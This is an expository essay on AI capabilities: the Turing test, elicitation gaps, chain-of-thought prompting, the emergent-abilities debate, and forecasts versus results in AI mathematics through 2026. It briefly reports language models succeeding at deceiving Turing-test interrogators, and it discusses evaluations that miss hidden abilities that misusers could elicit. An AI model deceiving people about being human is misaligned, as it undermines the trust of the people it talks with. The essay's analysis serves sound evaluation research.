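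In October 2025, a Royal Society meeting marking the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper called for the Turing test to be retired. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated people, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people." Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, thought ELIZA had shown this in the 1960s.

The objection that people are gullible is stronger against ELIZA's admirers than against the 2025 experiment. Gullible interrogators would choose at random in a side-by-side test, but these interrogators rejected ELIZA about three times in four. To win, a program has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to seem human. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, raised a stronger objection at the same meeting when she said that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of what human minds do. Jones and Bergen nearly agree, since they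 now think the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, granted that they "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test" but still called them deeply flawed imitators.

The launch of ChatGPT helps to separate these explanations. A hundred million people were excited by a machine that could hold a conversation when they could try it for themselves. Two years later, they were indifferent when a model passed a test of that ability, which many experts had stopped respecting. Familiarity and the test's poor reputation seem enough to explain the silence. Some people probably moved the standard as well, but nobody has documented it.

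Turing's second forecast has been less accurate than his first. In 2025, anyone who spoke of machines thinking at the Royal Society could still expect to be contradicted.

The most practical consequence is that people can no longer be sure whether a stranger online is a person, however the argument about intelligence is settled. Kevin Warwick, who spoke for the Reading contest in 2014, called Eugene Goostman's success a wake-up call about cybercrime. Jones gave a similar warning in 2026, with far better grounds, saying that the test is "a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it.

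## Language-model abilities discovered after release

In a Turing test, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human about twice as often when its prompt told it to adopt a persona as when it didn't. Unlike a chess program, which always plays to win, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Its apparent ability therefore depends on what people type, which tools they connect to it and how long they let it run.

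*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to get the best performance from a model. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance on a test and the best performance it can be made to give. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what that best performance is. When a later tester gets a better result from the same model, the earlier gap must have been at least as large as the improvement.

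### How a developer can miss an ability

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. They can forecast its average prediction error, called the *loss*, quite accurately from the size of the model and the amount of data and computing. But they don't choose its abilities one by one, and *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) points out that specific capabilities are unpredictable even though the loss is predictable. It argues that the predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable capabilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen when they release them.

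Users discovered many abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3 after its release in 2020. *GPT-3*, a long survey by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists some of them. Sharif Shameem found that the model could write the code for parts of a web page from a plain description, and Harley Turan found that it could match emoji with plausible color codes. OpenAI could have tested for either ability, but somebody would have had to think of it first, and no list of things to try is complete.

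Even a tester who thinks of the right task may use the wrong prompt. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern speculates about why GPT-3 did badly at arithmetic when people asked it only for the answer. The model has nowhere to keep intermediate results except in the text it has already written. People seldom write out their working, so a model that imitates their writing usually goes straight to the answer, which on a long problem is a guess.

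### Thinking step by step

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) at Google tested a way around this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models math word problems from several collections, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps. The usual method was to show the model a few problems with their answers and then ask a new one. The researchers kept the same eight solved problems but wrote out the working before each answer. One problem asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The usual prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new prompt first explained that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

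| Model | GSM8K score, examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 family (text-davinci-002) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 family, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a common measure of its size. Writing out their working made small models perform worse, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. Someone who first tried the idea on a small model to save money would have had good reason to drop it.

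The team also tested why writing out the steps helped. LaMDA scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computing time but no reasoning, and 6.1% when it explained its answer afterward. Both scores are about the same as with no working, so the improvement came from writing the steps before the answer.

A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples from the prompt and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote out its reasoning, they gave that reasoning back to it and asked for the final answer. The accuracy of text-davinci-002 rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems.

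The exact wording mattered. "Let's think" on its own raised the MultiArith score to only 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" lowered it to 15.5%. The full sentence also lowered the score on one set of commonsense questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%. When the model answered without reasoning, it scored 12.7% on a set of yes-or-no questions with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. Since guessing would score around 50%, the lower figure probably means that the model often failed to answer yes or no, and neither figure is good evidence of what it knew.

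### How long did people overlook it?

In his working note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak notes that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the one by Wei and colleagues, so it took a year and a half to discover that a public model was "much more capable than we'd thought". He suggests that this matters for AI risk because it may not be possible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release.

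The lesson may be right, but the large gains in the table come from models newer than the original GPT-3. OpenAI gave text-davinci-002 further training on data from as late as June 2021, so nobody could have tested it in 2020. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 on MultiArith. It scored 3.3% with the question alone and 19.0% with the added sentence. With eight solved examples it scored 8.1%, which rose to 44.3% when the examples showed their working. The model released in 2020 therefore had a hidden ability, but a much weaker one than the famous figures suggest.

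According to Gwern, users also discovered the method almost at once, in July 2020, many of them through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They set up a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through a calculation one step at a time. The LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* records an early attempt. Its author got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the task into steps, but admitted almost giving up several times. Another user tried similar prompts in the same game and got much less impressive results.

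A commenter on the post fairly objected that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those in which the human had subtly supplied much of the reasoning. A long conversation full of hints doesn't show whether the ability belongs to the model or to its user. The later experiments largely avoid this ambiguity, because "Let's think step by step" contains no information about the problem.

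Reynolds and McDonell had already published nearly the same prompt in 2021, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They showed that it helped with a simple arithmetic problem but did not measure its effect on a large set of problems. Kojima and colleagues later tested it on MultiArith, where it scored 72.2%, only a few points below their own prompt.

GPT-3 could do multi-step arithmetic by July 2020 at the latest, when users demonstrated and disclosed the ability. Specialists accepted it in 2022, after researchers had measured the effect on standard tests. For most of the delay, the ability was public, but there was no measurement that specialists would trust. AlphaGo's developer had known of its ability months before the public did, whereas hobbyists knew of GPT-3's before most experts did. Gwern writes that nobody had predicted the technique before the model's release.

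### What better elicitation is worth

Combining ways of eliciting an ability can raise scores further. PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022, scored 12.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, when given only the question. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised this to 43.0%. When Kojima and colleagues also had the model try each problem 40 times and took its most common answer, the score rose to 70.1%. Other researchers had already reached 74.4% by combining repeated attempts with solved examples in the prompt. A report that gave only the lowest score would have badly understated the model's ability.

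Gains on different tasks, such as arithmetic and answering factual questions, are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a developer trains a model with an amount of computing *C* and then improves it with some technique, and a model without the technique would need *C′* of training computing to do equally well, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and math. The team estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train, so the compute-equivalent gain from the tools was more than 20 on those tests.

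Most of the techniques they studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computing would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Step-by-step prompting matched a more than ninefold increase on many tests. It needs no training, though each answer takes about ten times as much computing. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best matched a more than 26-fold increase on a math test, but used about 200 times the usual computing per answer.

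Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single one of these estimates. Many are lower bounds, because they could often show only that an improved model had beaten some larger one. The gains are also often narrow. OpenAI's method for training GPT-3 to follow instructions improved that ability as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute would have, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. It is also unclear how much the techniques would help in combination.

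Giving a model a calculator arguably adds an ability instead of revealing one. The distinction matters when dating a milestone, because anyone could have typed the step-by-step sentence into GPT-3 in 2020, but a tool invented in 2023 could not have made a model capable in 2020. It matters much less for safety, because a person who wants to misuse a model can connect it to tools too.

Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, so many more people can afford to improve an advanced model than to build one. Developers testing a model before release therefore have to allow for techniques that others will invent later, which is why Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer.

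Recent work suggests that the problem has continued with newer models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that changing how testers elicited a model's abilities made much more difference than switching model versions on certain tasks in which the model acts on its own over many steps. The paper calls this problem the "publication elicitation gap" when it occurs in academic research, where authors may have limited access to models and results take time to appear. Readers who rely on journals to learn what AI can do may therefore be reading about old models that researchers had not tested well.

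*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied how models perform when they may write more text on each task and submit answers repeatedly. It used one simple *scaffold* (the program around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps) and left out more elaborate methods, such as having the model explore several approaches at once. The authors therefore regard their results as a "conservative lower bound" on what extra computing can achieve. Extra computing helped only weakly on HealthBench, a medical test, possibly because more thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned. The authors say the grading or the scaffold could also be responsible.

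Some developers now promise to take elicitation seriously. One safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to fine-tuning the model, optimizing its prompts and connecting it to useful tools before judging what it can do. It also says the company's effort should match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The reviewers gave this 75% and asked what resources the company had in mind. The question is reasonable, because a company that expects misuse by a lone amateur will test much less thoroughly than one that expects misuse by a government.

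### Sudden jumps or harsh scoring?

Elicitation would be less of a worry if developers could roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that they can't do this for some abilities. It called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models' scores on a set of arithmetic problems stayed near zero until the models had about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

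Even a model's own developers can draw the wrong conclusion from its failures. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's basic design might be at fault and proposed trying another. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance.

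In 2023 three computer scientists at Stanford, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only when all *L* tokens are right, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

*p*<sup>*L*</sup>

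Suppose a task takes ten steps and every one has to be right. If errors are independent, which the paper admits is not strictly true, a model that gets 70% of steps right will complete the task about 3% of the time, because 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.03. At 90% per step it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time. Going from 50% to 70% per step is a large improvement, but it barely shows on a chart of completed tasks, because success rises only from 0.1% to 3%. Small tests make the improvement even harder to see. With a true success rate of 3%, a test of 20 problems will show no successes more than half the time.

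The same arithmetic helps explain why step-by-step prompting works so well. If writing out its reasoning raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 99% per step, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 90% without any change to the model.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, ability improved smoothly with size. With many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on one of two scores that give no partial credit. (This is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those scores anyway.)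 They then produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them just as harshly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement, and on six tasks they found that the loss improved even while small models scored near zero. They thought the explanation incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to produce a long answer exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since raising the probability of the right answer doesn't change the score until that answer becomes the most probable. When they scored one family of models, LaMDA, on its probabilities instead, its jumps disappeared.

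Some sudden improvements remained even under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss on training text instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice exams, including the 57-subject exam that Wei and colleagues had used, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same pattern appeared when the researchers scored the probabilities that models gave to the answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. How well the models learned the biographical facts changed abruptly at a certain model size and at a certain proportion of biographies. Both changes also appeared in the loss, which is a continuous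 measure.

Other explanations for apparent jumps in ability do not depend on scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a test combining easy and hard questions can show a threshold that hides smoother progress within each group. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models are just predictably better at learning from examples in a prompt and following instructions. On that view, some apparent jumps in ability are jumps in how easily testers can elicit it.

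So Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the original examples, especially in arithmetic, but "mirage" was too strong as a general verdict. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

Even where the jumps do come from scoring, they can still surprise forecasters, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one serious error may not run, and a person following a ten-step procedure may get nothing from nine correct steps. Stanford HAI's article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* concluded that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable", but the smooth measure helps only a forecaster who chose it in advance, has enough test problems and knows how accurate each step must be. Someone who records only whether the whole task succeeded will still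 see the ability arrive suddenly.

### What a failed test shows

A model that passes a test without having seen the answers has the ability, but a failure means only that this attempt to elicit the ability failed. Gwern wrote that sampling a model's answers "can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it lacks an ability, and stronger evidence when skilled people have tried many methods. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of the original GPT-3 scored below 7% on MultiArith with all four kinds of prompt that Kojima and colleagues tried, including the two that greatly raised the largest version's score. This is much better evidence of inability than a low score from one prompt. But few researchers before 2022 would have known to include those two prompts, and testers today can't include methods that haven't been discovered yet.

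A developer's evidence that a model is below a capability threshold consists mostly of failed attempts to elicit the capability, and how much those failures show depends partly on who was trying. While working on their chain-of-thought paper, Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

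## Mathematics: forecasts and results, 2021–2026

Since 2021, several groups of forecasters have estimated the probability that AI would reach particular levels in mathematics by given dates, and the deadlines for many of their questions have now passed. No other area of AI has such a well-documented set of numerical forecasts. Most forecasters underestimated progress. Results have been recognized quickly once achieved. In November 2026, the maintainers of a proof-checking language took only a day to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with an AI model.

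### The MATH forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his research group created MATH, a collection of contest problems without multiple-choice options. At least one person told them the collection was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them.

That month Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a website where professional forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score on MATH, and on three other tests, as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Their central estimate for MATH was 12.7% in 2022 and a little over 50% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 estimate was so high. But *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score on 30 June 2022 was already 50.3%, far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution for that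 date.

The forecasters may have erred partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, and some may not have tried very hard. Steinhardt therefore looked at forecasts without these problems. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by then. Machine-learning researchers had made no formal predictions, but Steinhardt thought most of them would have done worse than the professional forecasters.

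The low starting score was also a poor guide to what models could do. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that nobody had yet tried step-by-step prompting on the problems. With so few attempts, the forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range of outcomes.

The forecasters were also unlucky with the date, because Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, they would have looked slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps this large, a single yearly score is weak evidence of whether a forecaster understood what was coming.

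The next year's forecasts were more accurate. Steinhardt published his own forecast, with reasons, in July 2022, and the score a year later was 69.6%, close to the middle of his range. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranks himself about level with the Metaculus crowd and puts Hypermind last. He acknowledges that he was judging his own work, and on only two questions. Still, the improvement suggests that people could forecast a year ahead reasonably well once they had seen one jump and had to write down where the next gains might come from.

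Two comments on that post describe limits of any such contest. One participant had skipped some questions because they knew GPT-4's results many months before the public did. Another person pointed out that GPT-4 had since reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. The contest's rules did not allow calculators, so that score would not have counted.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance isn't simply wrong if it happens. The usual way to grade such a forecast is the *Brier score*,

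(*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. To compare forecasters, one averages their scores over many questions.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup>, which is lowest when *p* = *q*.

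In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in the subjects of the questions. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship of high-school mathematics. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to this and three other AI results:

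| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.84. Both scores are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better. If no AI had won gold, the scores would have been about 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have done slightly better.

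One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. All four results in the table went the same way, but they are not independent, since better language models would raise all the scores together. The forecasters had also been warned, which is stronger evidence against them. The Minerva result came out close to the deadline for the tournament's first round, and the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. At least one participant later cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning "to not underestimate future progress", and the superforecasters raised their estimates, but not by enough.

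The superforecasters and experts were not bad forecasters in general. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had come due by 2025. Both overestimated progress in green technology. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules do well when change is slow, as it was on many of the questions, but predicting no change would have failed badly on AI.

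### Olympiad gold, July 2025

The Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points, spread over two days, and contestants must write full proofs. About one in twelve wins gold. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), no AI system could earn a single point in 2023. In 2024 two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, together finished one point short of gold.

The 2025 Olympiad took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Three former Olympiad medalists had graded the proofs for the company. On 21 July DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators. The official grading made DeepMind's result easier to trust, but OpenAI also published its proofs, so anyone with the skill could check them. Few people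 seem to have disputed either score.

A gold medal in 2025 looked far less likely in 2022 than it did in early 2025. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) shows a forecast from before the contest with a median date of December 2025 and a 50% chance that the date would fall between June 2025 and September 2026. Only 21 people had taken part, and the question required a model that the public could use, which neither winner was. They expected a gold medal soon even with that stricter condition. Forecasters had evidently made most of the revision earlier, probably after the near miss in 2024.

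The public was also closer to having such a model than the announcements suggested. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which appeared the same month, describes how outsiders reached gold level on the same problems by having a language model repeatedly check and revise its proofs. This is another case where a better procedure revealed an ability that a model's ordinary answers did not show.

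Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records two forecasts from 2022 on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance, and Christiano, who disagrees with him about AI, gave it a lower one. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score is about 0.71, which is better than either tournament group's but worse than a 50% forecast would have scored. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025, which is consistent with that low estimate.

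Some mathematicians were not impressed by the medals. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* objected that a language model's reasoning can sound logical without being a real proof. It expressed more confidence in systems that write proofs a computer can check. The start-up Harmonic had produced such proofs for five of the six problems, although these systems needed the questions in a special form and took days to answer them. The objection was reasonable, since human graders can check six proofs but not hundreds.

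### From contest problems to open ones

An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, whereas experts may have failed for decades to solve an open problem, and it might have no solution within reach. By early 2026, AI systems had solved a few of the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It was hard to judge how significant this was, because in some cases perhaps nobody had seriously tried the problem, or an old paper already contained a similar solution.

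By July the evidence was better. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) concluded that AI had independently made significant contributions to research. It cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a long-standing conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

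On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, describing 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimated that each had cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems and failed on more than nine out of ten. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech et al. consider normal for research at this level.

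Many mathematicians had not expected such results. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses that week. Tim Santens had thought one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, "was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found a favorite technique of his, borrowed from a distant branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems, and wrote, "I am stunned." People with strong feelings were probably the most likely to write in, so the collection can't show how the average mathematician felt.

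Some objected to the release itself. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the Association for Human Mathematics, which complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He disagreed with the group, though he wanted AI companies to behave better. Unlike the arguments that followed Deep Blue, this one concerned whether the work was welcome, so a person could object while accepting every proof.

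*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any single year of that earlier period was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release, they made up 21%. These figures do not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a single exception can settle a question.

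### What a computer-checked proof certifies

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for *s* > 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½, and this controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

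Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in a day. It was written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user states a theorem in formal notation and supplies the steps of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from a few basic assumptions, or axioms, and from theorems it has already checked, and it rejects the proof if any step fails.

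In April 2025, Logan (2025) offered the Lean community a formalization of the hypothesis that ran without errors and had no marked gaps, while saying it was open to testing. Code like that can still fail to prove the hypothesis, for example because it assumes the hard part as an axiom or proves a different statement that looks similar.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out these possibilities. They needed to know that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the statement before any proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one. Dozens of people then ran Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed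 that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was the one in Mathlib. In case Lean's own kernel had a fault, volunteers also ran several checking programs by different teams, which all accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

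The mathematician Andrew Sutherland publicly logged his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 Universal Time on the day of the release. Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17, and an independent checker accepted the whole proof at 19:05. Sutherland used Anthropic's own Claude to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs that anyone can run, and many other people did. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 the next day.

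Human referees can take years to check a proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. After several years the referees were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales led a project that finished checking it by computer in 2014.

Checking a formal proof is so fast because people no longer have to follow the argument, only to agree that a short formal statement means what it should. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis but harder for OpenAI's October results. About 42% of those came with complete Lean proofs, but according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems. Blind contests such as CASP speed up agreement in a similar way, by fixing the test before anyone knows the answer.

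Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes earlier projects that needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. It also explains the *de Bruijn factor*, the length of the computer's version of a proof divided by the length of the human one, which can be large. AI models now do much of this translation, so a new result can come with a proof that a computer can check.

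Certification nearly eliminates the delay between disclosure and acceptance, but it does not shorten the delay before disclosure. Anthropic chose when to publish, and outsiders do not know when its models first became able to find the proof. The certificate also does not show how much of the work was Alpöge's. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians can accept the certified proof without understanding it, and they will now try to understand it.

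Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, cannot verify most dangerous capabilities, because nobody can write "this model could help a novice make a weapon" as a theorem.

### Could anyone have seen 2026 coming?

The direction of progress was visible in the scores. The best MATH score rose from 7% to 70% in two years, and Olympiad results went from nothing to gold in two more years. In October 2025, *The Shape of Math To Come* compared mathematics to chess, putting elite high-school mathematics at a rating of about 2300, and asked why AI should not eventually reach 2800 and beyond. Early in 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* stated that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved.

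The speed of progress was much harder to foresee. A score on contest problems cannot rise above 100%, and nobody knew how to estimate the chance of solving an open problem from a gold medal. Humans had resolved fewer than 32 of djbinder's top 100 in 34 years, less than one a year, so extending that trend would also have predicted fewer than one resolution in the six months when 32 were resolved.

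Part of the explanation may be that a proof, like an arithmetic answer scored by exact match, counts only if every step is right. If so, some progress before 2026 did not show up in the count people cared about most. Low costs would then have made the change look more abrupt, because a company whose model could solve one such problem could afford to try thousands.

Forecasts made in January 2026 were also too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made that month for the year. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By the summer the author had decided that this prediction had clearly failed, though on a closer look the case was more ambiguous. Another prediction, about how long a software task AI could complete, already seemed too low in early March. Around the start of the year, the mathematician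 Daniel Litt was still discussing whether AI could ever solve one of the million-dollar problems, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, and AI solved one within months.

Forecasters who followed the subject closely were wrong about 2026 even though they had much more information than the tournament's participants had in 2022. They knew about Minerva, the silver medal and the gold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and keeping a record of who does well. This would help identify the better forecasters, but the events of 2026 suggest that even a forecast for the same year can be badly out of date by the summer.

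Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for the change, along with evidence that AI was already accelerating work inside the AI companies.

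Patel describes a series of leaps, from a model that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, to one that could barely solve contest problems in 2024, to a gold medal in 2025 and a million-dollar problem in 2026. This makes the change look a little more sudden than it was, because DeepMind's specialized systems nearly won gold in 2024. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI has so far shown little sign of asking deep new questions or opening new fields, but replies that AI solved a million-dollar problem without those abilities, and that AI research may need them less than mathematics does.

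How much one should update on these results depends mostly on whether other work resembles mathematics, where a model can check its own answers. The economist Ege Erdil thinks progress in other fields will take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), released a week after the Riemann proof, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, arguing the other side, put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

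## Biological weapons: the threshold developers could not rule out

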